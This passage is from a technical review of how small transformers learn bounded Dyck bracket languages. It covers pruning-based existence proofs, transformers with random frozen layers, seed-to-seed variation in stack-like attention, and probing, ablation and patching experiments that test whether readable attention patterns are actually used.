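| Layers in each feed-forward network | 2 | 4 |
| Feed-forward width | $w$ | $O(\max(m,w)\,L\log\frac{w m L N}{\varepsilon\delta})$ |

Wen and colleagues prune two random layers to imitate each target layer. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so a pair of random matrices can imitate the target's product just as a pair of random weights imitates one weight. The value matrix has no such partner in this architecture, and pruning cannot turn a single random matrix into an arbitrary one. They therefore prune the random value matrix to an invertible block, without controlling the block's entries, and prune the layer before it so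 that its output already includes the block's inverse. The block and its inverse cancel, leaving the value matrix the target needs.

Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, avoid this detour. In standard multi-head attention, an output matrix follows the value matrix, so the two also form a product, and one random attention layer can replace one target layer. In their experiments, the error shrank by about 6% with each added hidden dimension. They present their proof as the first for attention, although Wen and colleagues had published a version two years earlier. Otsuka and colleagues leave out LayerNorm, and Wen and colleagues give it an adjustable bypass, because its effect is hard to undo.

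Errors also build up from layer to layer. To keep the final error below $\varepsilon$, the proof approximates each target layer to within

$$\Big(\frac{C}{1000L^2}\Big)^{4L-3}\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the floor below which LayerNorm stops rescaling. For L = 2 and a floor of 0.001, that is about $10^{-33}\varepsilon$. No single random weight would ever come so close, but with subsets it takes only about 110 further halvings of the error. The number of halvings grows roughly in proportion to L, which explains the extra factor of L in the widths.

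This uses 2L of the 4L layers, and the others have to pass their input through unchanged. Setting a layer's value matrix to zero switches off its attention, so the feed-forward network receives the layer's input unchanged and only has to return it. Since $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a small ReLU network can return its input exactly, and a pruned random one can do so approximately.

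### Two networks with one matrix in common

The spare layers, which are not needed to approximate the target, can sit at any depth. This gives Corollary 3. For any weight matrix in the random transformer and any two L-layer targets that compute different functions, with high probability the random transformer has two prunings, one close to each target, in which that matrix is identical.

To see why, take L = 2, so that the random transformer has eight layers, and pick a matrix in the third. One target might predict brackets in Dyck(2, 4) and the other might predict `(` whatever the input:

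| Random layers | First pruning | Second pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | first layer of the bracket predictor | first layer of the constant predictor |
| 3 | passes its input through | passes its input through |
| 4 and 5 | second layer of the bracket predictor | second layer of the constant predictor |
| 6 to 8 | pass their input through | pass their input through |

Layer 3 does the same thing in both networks, so both can use the same pruned version of it. Someone who sees only a matrix from this layer cannot tell which network it came from. For a matrix in layer 4, the working layers could be 1 to 2 and 5 to 6. Whichever layer is chosen, there are always enough other layers to serve as the working layers.

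A weakness of the proof is that the shared matrix in the example belongs to a layer that does nothing useful in either network. The proof therefore does not show that a matrix that contributes to a network's output could be part of two different algorithms. One could reach much the same conclusion without any random weights, by inserting the same useless layer into two existing networks. The lottery ticket argument adds that both networks can be made from a single starting network just by deleting weights.

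An idle layer can still mislead someone who inspects only its query matrix. An all-zero value matrix shows that the layer is idle. But when the values are zero, the queries have no effect, so the query matrix can have any pattern, including one that looks meaningful.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern which solutions exist. The networks in the corollary come from pruning random weights rather than from training, the usual way to make a transformer, and they are four times as deep as they need to be. The proof gives no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce such a case. It also covers only one matrix at a time. In the example above, someone who also looked at layers 1, 2, 4 and 5 could in principle tell the two networks apart.

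### Random layers with trained embeddings

A more convincing example would have shared matrices that contribute substantially to the network's computation. Zhong and Andreas (2024) come close to this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They froze the random starting weights of every attention and feed-forward layer in a two-layer transformer, and trained only the embeddings of the symbols and positions and the last matrix, which converts the final vector into a prediction.

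One of their tasks was to decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The string ends with a question mark, where the network gives its answer. Uniformly random strings would be too easy, because most of them are unbalanced, so two thirds of the strings started out balanced. Random swaps and flips then altered many of the strings. These are the median accuracies over ten runs:

| Trained parts | Vectors with 16 entries | Vectors with 1,024 entries |
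|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and last matrix | 87.3% | 100% |
| Everything | 100% | 92.3% |

Zhong and Andreas attribute the 92.3% to poorly chosen training settings, so it isn't evidence that random layers are better. The 100% is more striking, because only 90,112 of that network's weights were trained, about 0.4% of the total, and the other 25.2 million were frozen. Leaving the position embeddings random too cut the trained weights to 8,192 without lowering accuracy. Training only the last matrix lowered it to 92.3%.

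Zhong and Andreas also trained such networks on modular addition, decimal addition and looking up an item in a list, again with 100% accuracy at the larger size. The internal weights are drawn at random, independently of the task, so the same draw could serve for all four tasks. The attention and feed-forward matrices therefore hold no information about what the network does, even taken together. This is a much stronger result than Corollary 3, and here the network does use the matrices.

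The information is in the embeddings instead, and some of it is readable. For modular addition, the embeddings of the numbers formed a circle, as they do in fully trained networks. The attention patterns could be readable too. In the look-up task, each value attended to its label in the first layer, and the query attended to the correct value in the second. Attention patterns depend on the embeddings as well as the query and key matrices, so they can reflect the task even when those matrices do not.

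Zhong and Andreas conclude that training the embeddings steers the computation into a small subspace where the random layers already do roughly what the task requires. In the parenthesis task, ten directions accounted for 85.8% of the variation in the vectors after the first layer, while the ten most variable single entries accounted for only 4.0%. These networks are not lottery tickets, because no connections have been removed and the computation isn't confined to a few units.

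A small subspace is enough here because the task needs little memory. Zhong and Andreas sketch a fixed-width solution with the same first layer as the counting network that Yang and colleagues describe. The second layer attends to the position where depth divided by position is lowest, taking the latest in a tie. In a balanced string, the last position attends to itself. In `())(`, the last position attends to the third symbol, where the depth has dropped below zero, and the network rejects the string.

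Random transformers performed worse on more demanding computations. When Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of these networks to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 32.

Zhong and Andreas overstate their result when they write that their work confirms what Wen and colleagues proved about bounded Dyck languages. Their parenthesis task has a single bracket type and needs only counting. They also trained a version in which each position adds up everything before it, with no learned attention weights, and it reached 97.32%.

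### Later work on random attention

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) provides a theory for these results. It proves that, with probability 1, a wide enough transformer with random weights can exactly reproduce any smaller transformer with the same number of layers and heads, if the embedding can be chosen freely. The theorem covers a simplified architecture with attention but no feed-forward networks, LayerNorm or residual connections.

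In their hand-built version, the embedding gives each position several copies of its input, already transformed by the target's query, key and value matrices. The fixed matrices only have to select the right copy at the right time, so the embedding is in effect a program that the rest of the network runs. Random matrices mix the copies instead of selecting one, but a suitable embedding can compensate unless the matrices are degenerate, which has probability zero.

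The required width is moderate for small networks. A two-layer target with 50-dimensional vectors and heads needs a width of 300 if it has one head and 800 if it has two. With several heads, the required width grows exponentially with depth, and Liu and colleagues show that no method that copies the target's attention patterns can avoid this. With trained embeddings, both their hand-built network and the random one reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy at balancing parentheses.

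This construction hides the algorithm from someone who reads the internal weights, but not from someone who reads the attention patterns, because it copies those exactly from the target. When attention is uniform on Dyck(k, D), reading the attention patterns does not reveal the algorithm, but reading the internal weights does.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested how much the attention has to adapt at all. In one variant they froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else. In another they replaced attention with a fixed random mixing of positions that ignores the input entirely:

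| Task | Standard transformer | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses, one type | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Looking up an item in a list | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |

The parentheses task hardly distinguishes the three designs, but the lookup task does, because it requires the network to attend to different places depending on what the list contains. A network with frozen query and key weights can still change where it attends, since its trained parts can change the vectors those weights act on, but a network with fixed mixing cannot. Balancing one type of parenthesis is therefore a weak test of whether attention matters, and Dong and colleagues did not test two or more types.

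## What attention looks like across repeated training runs

The proofs show which networks can exist, but not which ones training produces. To find out, researchers train the same network many times from different random starting weights and compare the attention patterns. Wen and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the second layer's attention changed from run to run and usually did not look like a stack. Two later groups trained similar networks on larger Dyck languages, and nearly all of those networks showed the stack-like pattern. The results conflict partly because the groups measured attention differently, and probably also because they chose different languages.

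### The training runs of 2023

Wen and colleagues trained transformers on complete strings from Dyck(2, 4) with fewer than 28 brackets. Opening and closing brackets were equally likely wherever the rules allowed both. Each network had two layers with one head each and, in most runs, vectors of width 50. All predicted the closing bracket at the end of a prefix with at least 97% accuracy.

Changing only the random starting weights changed the second layer's attention. Wen and colleagues plotted several examples with a box around the stack top in each row, and in typical networks the heavy attention weights did not line up with the boxes. They also compared networks without any position encoding to networks given a single number proportional to position. Both kinds passed 97% accuracy, with different attention patterns. Not all of these comparisons isolate a single change, because one of the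 four plotted networks had width 200 and a learning rate of 0.0003, while the other three had width 50 and a learning rate of 0.003.

In another set of runs, Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed table of vectors, one for each combination of bracket and depth. This is a minimal first layer by construction. They wrote the table in three ways:

- 16 entries, with a single 1 that identifies the combination
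- 8 entries, with one 1 for the bracket and another for the depth
- 6 entries, with one 1 for the bracket and two more numbers for the depth, namely the cosine and sine of the angle in Yao and colleagues' construction

All three tables hold the same information, but the second layer's attention patterns differed from table to table, and most were not stack-like. The format matters because an attention score is a dot product of two linearly transformed vectors. With 16 entries per vector, the network can learn any table of scores between combinations if its queries and keys are large enough, but with 6 it can't, because every score must be linear in the six entries of each vector.

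The patterns also differed between networks trained on the 16-entry table at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.003. Here too, the learning rate may not be the only cause, because the training details for one of the two describe a network with no residual link or feed-forward network.

Finally, Wen and colleagues fixed the attention scores at zero, which makes attention uniform for any input, and trained everything else. These networks reached more than 99% accuracy. This fills part of a gap in the theory, where the proof for uniform attention needed a six-layer feed-forward network. Wen and colleagues mention no special feed-forward network for these runs, so ordinary ones are apparently enough for strings of this length. The result does not show that a network would learn uniform attention if its attention scores were also trained.

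### Measuring the differences

To put a number on the differences, Wen and colleagues defined the attention variation between two patterns $A$ and $B$ on the same input as

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\,(A_{ij}-B_{ij})^2.$$

The variation between two networks is zero if their attention patterns are identical. The researchers trained 40 networks of each kind, computed the second-layer patterns on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`, which contains every bracket at every depth, and averaged the variation between networks. For comparison, they did the same with patterns whose rows were drawn at random from all sets of weights that sum to 1.

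In an appendix they repeated the experiment with prefixes, which may end while some brackets are still open, instead of complete strings:

| Networks | Variation, complete string | Variation, prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, position as one number | 2.20 | 11.92 |
| Ordinary first layer, no position encoding | 2.27 | 14.51 |
| Minimal first layer (16-entry table) | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Random patterns | 2.85 | not reported |

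On the complete string, the attention patterns of two ordinary networks differed almost as much as two random patterns. With a minimal first layer, the variation fell to 0.24, less than a tenth of the random value. Wen and colleagues suggest that the fixed first layer constrains training so strongly that the starting weights have little effect. The varied patterns described above are consistent with this result because they came from different tables and learning rates, while the 0.24 came from different starting weights with the same table. Low variation doesn't show that the networks all learned a stack, since forty networks with the same meaningless pattern would score zero.

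Wen and colleagues also varied the language and the number of layers. In these runs they tested on 40 random sentences of length 19, for which the random baseline is 3.33. They changed the architecture slightly to match their theory, adding a residual link after the LayerNorm, and all the networks again exceeded 97%:

| Language | Layers | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
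| Dyck(2, 4) | 2 | 0.05 | 7.72 | |
| Dyck(2, 4) | 3 | 0.07 | 5.07 | 24.06 |
| Dyck(2, 8) | 2 | 0.09 | 7.58 | |
| Dyck(2, 8) | 3 | 0.06 | 5.56 | 23.59 |
| Dyck(3, 4) | 2 | 0.18 | 9.31 | |
| Dyck(3, 4) | 3 | 0.23 | 8.43 | 25.75 |
| Dyck(3, 8) | 2 | 0.18 | 7.00 | |
| Dyck(3, 8) | 3 | 0.15 | 6.28 | 25.45 |

Attention in the first layer is close to uniform in every run, as counting depth by averaging requires. Yao and colleagues' hand-built network also uses uniform attention in its first layer. The runs differ in their later layers.

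### Why the variation can exceed the random baseline

A variation of 24 against a random baseline of 3.33 looks odd, since nothing should be more different than random. But random rows are diffuse. When $n$ weights are drawn at random and must sum to 1, most of them are close to $1/n$, so two such rows look rather alike. Their expected squared difference is

$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n(n+1)},$$

which is never more than 1/3 and falls to about 0.09 for a row of 19. Adding up the rows gives 3.1 for 17 positions and 3.3 for 19, close to the 2.85 and 3.33 that Wen and colleagues obtained by simulation.

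Sharp rows can differ by much more. If one network puts all of a row's weight on position 3 and another puts it all on position 5, the row contributes $(1-0)^2 + (0-1)^2 = 2$. With 19 positions the maximum is 36, because the first position can attend only to itself and the other 18 rows contribute up to 2 each. The third-layer values are about two thirds of this maximum, which means that different runs learned to concentrate attention on different positions.

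The same thing happened with the prefixes. Wen and colleagues trace the high values there to a contrast between networks that attend mostly to the current position and networks that attend mostly to the start of the string. A value of 14.51 corresponds to complete disagreement in about seven rows. (For strings of 28 symbols, random patterns would score about 4.)

Neither of these patterns necessarily helps the prediction much. Attention from a bracket to itself adds no information that its own vector does not already contain, and attention to the start token returns the same vector every time. So some of the variation may come from rows where attention has little effect on the prediction. This might also explain the third layer. Two layers are enough for the task, so a third may be unnecessary, and its attention could then take any pattern. This is a guess, since Wen and colleagues did not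 test what the third layer contributes.

### What the averages leave open

Attention variation weights every row equally, but most rows don't matter for matching brackets, because a network needs to look back only from closing brackets at depth 1 or more. In `[[[[]]]](((())))`, that is six of the sixteen brackets.

Two networks could therefore put all their attention on the top of the stack in those six rows and still have a variation of 20, if in the other ten rows one attends to the start token and the other to the current position. That would be seven times the random baseline, even though both networks use a stack wherever they need one. The compatibility measure of Ebrahimi and colleagues left out the ten rows, so a network could score perfectly on compatibility and still have a high variation from other networks.

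The average also doesn't show how the differences are distributed across pairs. A uniform pattern and a perfectly sharp one differ by $1 - 1/n$ in a row of $n$ weights, which adds up to about 13 on this string. If 36 of the 40 networks were exactly uniform and 4 were perfectly stack-like, the average over all pairs would be around 2.4, close to the reported 2.20. Forty networks that all differ moderately could give the same average. The plotted examples show several distinct patterns, but not how common each one is.

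Wen and colleagues write that networks trained in the standard way "do not typically produce stack-like attention patterns". They support this with plots and measurements of attention variation, but don't report what share of the networks were stack-like or how much attention weight fell on the top of the stack. They give strong evidence that runs with the same accuracy can end up with very different attention, but weaker evidence on how rare the stack-like pattern is, which was one of their original questions.

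### Networks that learned the stack-like pattern

Friedman and colleagues trained three networks with two layers, one head per layer and width 32 on 200,000 strings from Dyck(20, 10). As Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen in 2020, the second layer attended to the last unmatched opening bracket. To see how it found that bracket, Friedman and colleagues examined the queries and keys. Each vector's direction encoded depth and its length encoded position, with longer vectors at later positions. A longer key in the same direction gives a higher score, so the most recent bracket at the right depth gets the most attention. Yao and colleagues had produced the same effect by adding a small bonus for later positions.

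The network differed from the hand-built algorithm in some details. Its first layer attended broadly but gave extra weight to the first position, even in preliminary runs without a start token. The values in that layer recorded the bracket type and the position, though counting needs only +1 and −1. The second layer's vectors also recorded whether the depth was odd or even. This is useful because every bracket changes the depth by one, so two positions at the same depth are always an even number of steps apart. Friedman and colleagues note that the extra information in the first layer might mean that another algorithm was running alongside the one they recognised.

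They did not report the weight on the stack top for each network, but Sharma and colleagues did, for two-layer, one-head networks of width 16, 32 and 64 trained on Dyck(20, 10). They measured the weight only at closing brackets, where looking back matters. It was near 100% on Dyck(20, 10) and averaged 98.3% to 99.0% on four harder languages, up to Dyck(40, 18). Uniform attention would have given the stack top between 1.3% and 1.7%. In the network whose training they tracked, the stack-top weight had levelled off by step 5,000 of 500,000.

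Sharma and colleagues trained three more networks on Dyck(20, 10) and two more on Dyck(40, 18) to see whether the attention pattern depended on the starting weights, and they describe the pattern as stable. They also cite the four harder languages as evidence, saying that those networks had independent starting weights. However, their table of training runs lists the same seed (the number that sets the random starting weights) for all four.

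### The outlier

One additional seed led to a different solution with comparable accuracy, in which the first layer, but not the second, had the specialised attention. Given this network, Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the solution is unique.

It cannot simply be doing the usual look-up one layer earlier. A first-layer score depends only on the symbols and positions at its two ends, because no layer has yet computed the depth. The stack top depends on everything in between. Compare two prefixes that both end in `)`:

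| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Next closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prefix | `(` | `[` | `(` | `{` | `}` | `)` | `]` |
| Second prefix | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` | `}` |

In the first prefix the stack top is `[` at position 2, and in the second it is `{` at position 4. Both prefixes have the same symbols at positions 2, 4 and 6. In the outlier's first layer, the final bracket must therefore divide its attention between positions 2 and 4 in the same ratio in both prefixes, so it can't attend more to the stack top in both. The rest of the network must compensate, perhaps by a method closer to the balanced networks of Wen and colleagues. Nobody has published an analysis of the outlier.

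A similar outlier appeared outside the bracket task. Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture to match a verb to its subject in templated English sentences, with up to three distracting phrases between the two. Networks trained from four seeds all reached about 99% accuracy. Three of them retrieved the subject in the second layer, and the fourth did so partly in the first.

In the bracket experiments, one of about ten networks of width 64 was an outlier. If these were ten independent runs of the same experiment, the true rate of unusual solutions could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. These results show that the stack-like pattern is common under these conditions, but not that other solutions are rare.

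### Comparing the set-ups

The four groups trained on quite different data:

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 1 to 4 | 2 or 3 | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| Maximum depth | no cap | 4 or 8 | 10 | 10 to 18 |
| Length of training strings | 2 to 50 | under 28 | up to 512 | 22 to 512 on Dyck(20, 10), average 147 |
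| Training strings | 32,000 | not reported | 200,000 | 10,000, or 200,000 for harder languages |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Width | 256 | mostly 50 | 32 | 16 to 64 |
| Position encoding | none described | none, or one number | learned vector per position | learned vector per position |
| Seeds per setting | not reported | 40 in the main comparison | 3 | 1 to about 4 |
| Second-layer attention | on the stack top, if there is a start token | varies, mostly not stack-like | on the stack top | at least 98% on the stack top, with one outlier |

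The table and the training details rule out some explanations. Weight decay does not determine whether the stack-like pattern appears, because Friedman and colleagues used a little, Sharma and colleagues used none, and both found the pattern. Learning rates don't separate the groups either. Friedman and colleagues went up to 0.005, Sharma and colleagues used 0.0003, and Wen and colleagues used values in the same range.

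### What might explain the disagreement

No experiment has isolated the cause, so what follows is conjecture.

The size of the language is perhaps the best candidate for explaining which solution training finds. With uniform attention, Dyck(2, 4) needs 8 counters, one for each bracket type at each depth, and these fit easily into vectors of width 50. Dyck(20, 10) needs 200, and a network of width 32 cannot give each of them a direction at right angles to all the others. It could fit them in at smaller angles, but they would interfere with each other somewhat. Looking up the stack top takes far less room, so a larger language should make training more likely to find the look-up.

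Longer strings should also favor attention that goes straight to the stack top. Under uniform attention, an open bracket contributes 1/28 of the average on the longest strings used by Wen and colleagues, but only 1/512 on the longest strings in the later studies, so the feed-forward network has to detect a much weaker signal. Attention to the stack top avoids this dilution.

The 2020 results count against both ideas. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on strings of at most 50 symbols and found almost perfectly stack-like attention with only two bracket types and a wide model. So neither a large language nor long strings can be necessary. However, their measure counted a match in any of four heads, which made a match easier to find.

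Position encoding may also matter. Networks with a minimal first layer lack the position information they need to be stack-like on every string, so their patterns don't show which solutions training tends to produce when stack-like ones are possible. The two later studies gave every position its own learned vector, which makes it easy to identify the most recent tokens. But position encoding can't be the full explanation, because the ordinary networks of Wen and colleagues varied just as much with a position number as without one.

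Finally, the groups may disagree less than they seem to. Nobody has reported the stack-top weight at closing brackets for the 40 networks of Wen and colleagues. Some of these networks may put more weight on the stack top at closing brackets than the overall pattern suggests, particularly if the irregular rows are mostly ones where the network doesn't need to look back.

### Studies that vary one factor at a time

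Settling the question would require changing a single factor in one of these set-ups and measuring the stack-top weight over many seeds. Nobody appears to have done this for Dyck(k, D), but several experiments cover part of it.

Wen and colleagues trained networks on four languages, varying the number of bracket types and the depth separately. Going from Dyck(2, 4) to Dyck(3, 8) triples the number of counters from 8 to 24, but the second-layer variation in two-layer networks only falls from 7.7 to 7.0. The networks show no sign of converging on one pattern. However, 24 counters still fit into a width of 50, so these runs don't test the conjecture about size when the counters no longer fit.

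Ebrahimi and colleagues' comparison of models with and without a start token shows most clearly that one small design choice can determine whether the pattern appears. The start token does not explain the later disagreement, because Wen and colleagues also used one.

*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* varies where each layer normalises its vectors. It trains 100 two-layer networks on Dyck(8, 10) for each placement, with randomly drawn training settings. That sample is large enough to separate the effect of placement from luck. But the paper measures only how well each network predicts the next symbol, and does not examine the networks' attention patterns.

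In the most systematic comparison, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers on a simpler task, judging whether a finished string with one bracket type is valid. They combined one, two or three layers with two or four heads per layer and three strengths of weight decay, and trained each combination with every pairing of five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. A network could get every training string right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the totals of opening and closing brackets, so the training data did not determine which rule it would learn.

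Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention, at the end of the string, separates the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the positions where they do not. A string with any such excess is badly nested, so such a head tracks the string's structure. No one-layer network had one of these heads, and in deeper networks they never appeared in the first layer. In deeper networks, one kind of these heads was more common with weight decay. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference to which rule a network learned. The starting weights and the order of the data mattered about equally, and changing either one alone could shift accuracy by more than 90 percentage points on strings where the two rules give different answers.

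Networks that learned the same rule did not all have the same attention pattern. Among the two- and three-layer networks that rejected most of the badly nested strings, about a third had no head that separated positions with too many closing brackets from the rest. The heads that did this were of two main types. The first type attends to the positions with too many closing brackets. The second does so only if the string ends at such a position, and otherwise attends to the other positions. Of the networks with these heads, 81% had only the second type, 9% had only the first and 8% had both.

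This supports Wen and colleagues' main finding with far more runs and better control over the settings. The result only partly carries over to Dyck(k, D), because a task with one bracket type doesn't need a stack. The same sweep with many bracket types would be feasible but slow. Sharma and colleagues' networks for the harder languages have fewer than 140,000 weights, but each took six to eight hours to train.

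## Interventions that test whether a readable pattern is used

A network can learn a readable attention pattern without using it. To test for use, researchers change something inside a trained network and check whether its predictions change. Sharma and colleagues did this with networks that had learned stack-like attention and found that the networks could not work without it. Other studies describe readable patterns that have no effect on predictions. In networks with many heads, whether a pattern appears to be used often depends on how researchers intervene.

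### Three interventions on one string

For example, a network that has read `([]{}` must predict at the final `}` which closing bracket may come next. The top of the stack is `(`, so the answer is `)`.

A researcher can cut an attention link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Suppose the final `}` puts a weight of 0.98 on `(` and 0.005 on each of the other four brackets, including itself. Cutting the link to `(` drops its weight to zero and raises the other four to 0.25 each, because the weights must still sum to 1. The head then averages four brackets that do not determine the answer. Cutting the link to `[` instead would hardly matter, since the weight on `(` would only rise from 0.98 to 0.985.

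To remove a direction from the residual stream, the researcher first needs a probe. A linear probe for depth supplies a direction $u$, of length 1, along which the vectors vary with depth. The researcher then replaces the vector $h$ at each position with

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u,$$

which deletes everything $h$ contained along $u$ and leaves the rest alone. If the predictions survive, the network didn't need that direction from that point on.

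In activation patching, the model reads `([]{}` in a clean run, where the correct closing bracket is `)`, and `[[]{}` in a corrupted run, where it is `]`. The researcher saves a vector from the clean run, such as the one at the final `}` after the second layer's attention, and inserts it at the same place in the corrupted run. If the prediction changes from `]` to `)`, that vector carried the information that distinguishes the two strings.

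### What probes can read

Sharma and colleagues looked for three quantities in their two-layer, one-head networks: depth, stack top, and distance, which is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. They fitted the probes to the vectors leaving the final layer. Depth and distance are numbers, so they measured the correlation between the predicted and true values. For the stack top, they measured how often a classifier named the right bracket. These are the results for a network of width 64 trained on Dyck(20, 10):

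| Quantity | Same kind of string | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (correlation) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance (correlation) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Stack top (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns show results for depth and distance probes fitted on short or shallow strings and tested on strings at least 128 symbols long or at least 8 deep. The network, unlike the probes, had trained on strings just as long and deep.

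Distance is hardly readable. Even on familiar strings, the distance probe had a larger squared error than always guessing the average would have. The probe for depth did better, explaining between 71% and 89% of the variation in the four networks trained on harder languages, from Dyck(20, 18) to Dyck(40, 18).

### Cutting the link to the stack top

In the same four networks, Sharma and colleagues cut the second-layer link to the stack top and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners. On average, accuracy fell by 0.967. Cutting a random link instead lowered it by 0.014. Subtracting each drop from the original accuracy shows how little was left:

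| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck(20, 18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck(30, 14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck(40, 10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck(40, 18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The intervention reduced the networks to guessing, which shows that they need the value at the attended position and have no other way to find the type of the stack top. This is much better evidence than an attention plot, because a head can put 98% of its weight on a position whose value the rest of the network ignores.

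The random link is a weak control, however. When one position has 98% of the weight, a random link usually has almost none, so removing it could do little damage.

### Removing depth and distance

Removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not lower accuracy at all in the four harder networks. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed more and more of the directions that the probe used, and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. These are the drops in accuracy for the network of width 64 trained on Dyck(20, 10):

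| Directions removed, out of 64 | Distance probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions did more harm every time. The final vector has to specify which closing bracket comes next, and a random direction is likely to contain some of that information. The distance probe's directions seem to contain unusually little of it, at least up to 8. At 16, the results vary so widely that the removal must have barely affected performance in some trials and nearly destroyed it in others.

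Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable from the residual stream but not "behaviorally necessary" there. This conclusion needs qualifying because the probes read the final layer's output, after the second layer's attention has already located the stack top. If the ablation was also applied there, as the description suggests, it could not have changed where the second layer attends. A network could depend on depth to find the right bracket but not need it afterwards.

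In a follow-up experiment, Sharma and colleagues mapped the probe's directions through the second layer's query and key matrices, removed the resulting components from the queries and keys, and recomputed the attention. The attention weight on the stack top fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32. Removing the components from only the queries or only the keys also reduced it strongly. Keeping only these components was harmful too, so they are necessary but not sufficient for finding the stack top. Sharma and colleagues accept that attention probably uses the information that the probes read. This agrees with the networks of Friedman and colleagues, whose queries and keys encode depth. The evidence would be stronger if Sharma and colleagues had reported a random comparison for the queries and keys, as they did for the residual stream.

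Another of their results suggests that removing a direction can leave behind information the network uses. When they removed the stack-top direction that the classifier had found in the residual stream, accuracy fell far less than when they cut the attention link. They take this to mean that the network uses the stack top in the attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But attention can affect the prediction only by adding its output to the residual stream, which is the last matrix's only input. The residual stream must therefore contain the type of the stack top, and the network must use it. The ablation probably removed only part of it. If so, the zero effect for depth is also weaker evidence than it looks.

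### What patching adds

For the patching experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket and kept only the strings on which the network then predicted the wrong closing bracket. They saved the network's vectors from the original strings at five points: after the embedding, and after the attention and the feed-forward network in each layer. They then inserted these vectors one at a time into the run on the changed string, at the predicting position or up to three positions to either side.

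Patching at the predicting position had essentially no effect before the second layer's attention, and completely restored the clean prediction from that point on. Sharma and colleagues present this as locating the retrieval step, but they acknowledge in an appendix that the perfect score is "an architectural identity". After the last attention step, each position's prediction depends only on its own vector, so patching in the vector from the clean run must reproduce the clean output, whatever algorithm the network uses.

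Recovery after the embedding is also guaranteed to be zero, because the final bracket is the same symbol at the same position in both runs. The informative measurement is the one after the first layer, where the lack of recovery means that the layer had not yet brought the type of the stack top to the predicting position.

This patching result doesn't distinguish stack-like attention from the alternatives. In a network with a minimal first layer and uniform attention in the second, changing the type of `(` leaves the first layer's output at the final `}` unchanged. Patching before the second layer's attention would therefore recover nothing and patching after it would recover everything, as with stack-like attention.

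Cutting links is a more promising way to tell the solutions apart. In the uniform network, cutting the link to the stack top would also remove the answer. But cutting the link to the `[` of a finished pair would leave its partner `]` with nothing to cancel it, so links to finished pairs would matter too. Those links barely matter in the networks of Sharma and colleagues. Wen and colleagues do not report such a test on their own networks.

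### The subject-verb test

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiments on their templated subject-verb sentences. In a phrase like "the dog near the trees", followed by a marker for the verb, the network has to find "dog" and ignore "trees". The template removes other clues to the subject's number.

In three of the four networks, cutting the second-layer link from the verb marker to the subject lowered accuracy by about 0.50, to chance. The fourth network retrieved the subject partly in the first layer, so this cut alone was not enough to have the same effect, but cutting the links in both layers severely reduced accuracy. Someone who had studied the other three networks and then tested only the second layer of the fourth might have wrongly concluded that it did not use attention to find the subject.

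The other two parts of the test are less convincing. A probe decoded the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sentences, while a probe for the number of distracting phrases failed badly on unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues count this as another case of information that is decodable but not needed, but a probe's failure on new sentences doesn't show whether the network needs the information. They also report patching recovery of 0 after the embedding and 1 after the second layer's attention, but the design guarantees both values if the two sentences differ only in the subject.

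The paper acknowledges two limits. All the networks are small, and both tasks depend on finding a single earlier symbol, which may favour sharply focused attention.

### Readable patterns that play no part

Wen and colleagues ask whether a readable pattern can mislead. They prove in Proposition 1 that, for any query and key matrices in any number of layers, some choice of the last matrix makes the network's output zero on every input. The proof sets that matrix and its bias to zero. Every head in such a network could follow the stack perfectly without affecting the output.

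No one would train such a network on purpose, so they also give examples from training. They trained transformers to copy Dyck strings, which means that the output at each position must be the symbol at that same position. The residual stream already contains this symbol, so the network has no need to look anywhere else. But several of the trained networks had attention patterns that seem to mean something:

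- In a one-layer network with over 90% accuracy, the head attended only to closing brackets.
- In a four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to closing brackets, another to two particular kinds of bracket, and another to everything except one kind.
- In another four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, some attention went to closing brackets and some to the current position. Only attention to the current position is useful for copying.

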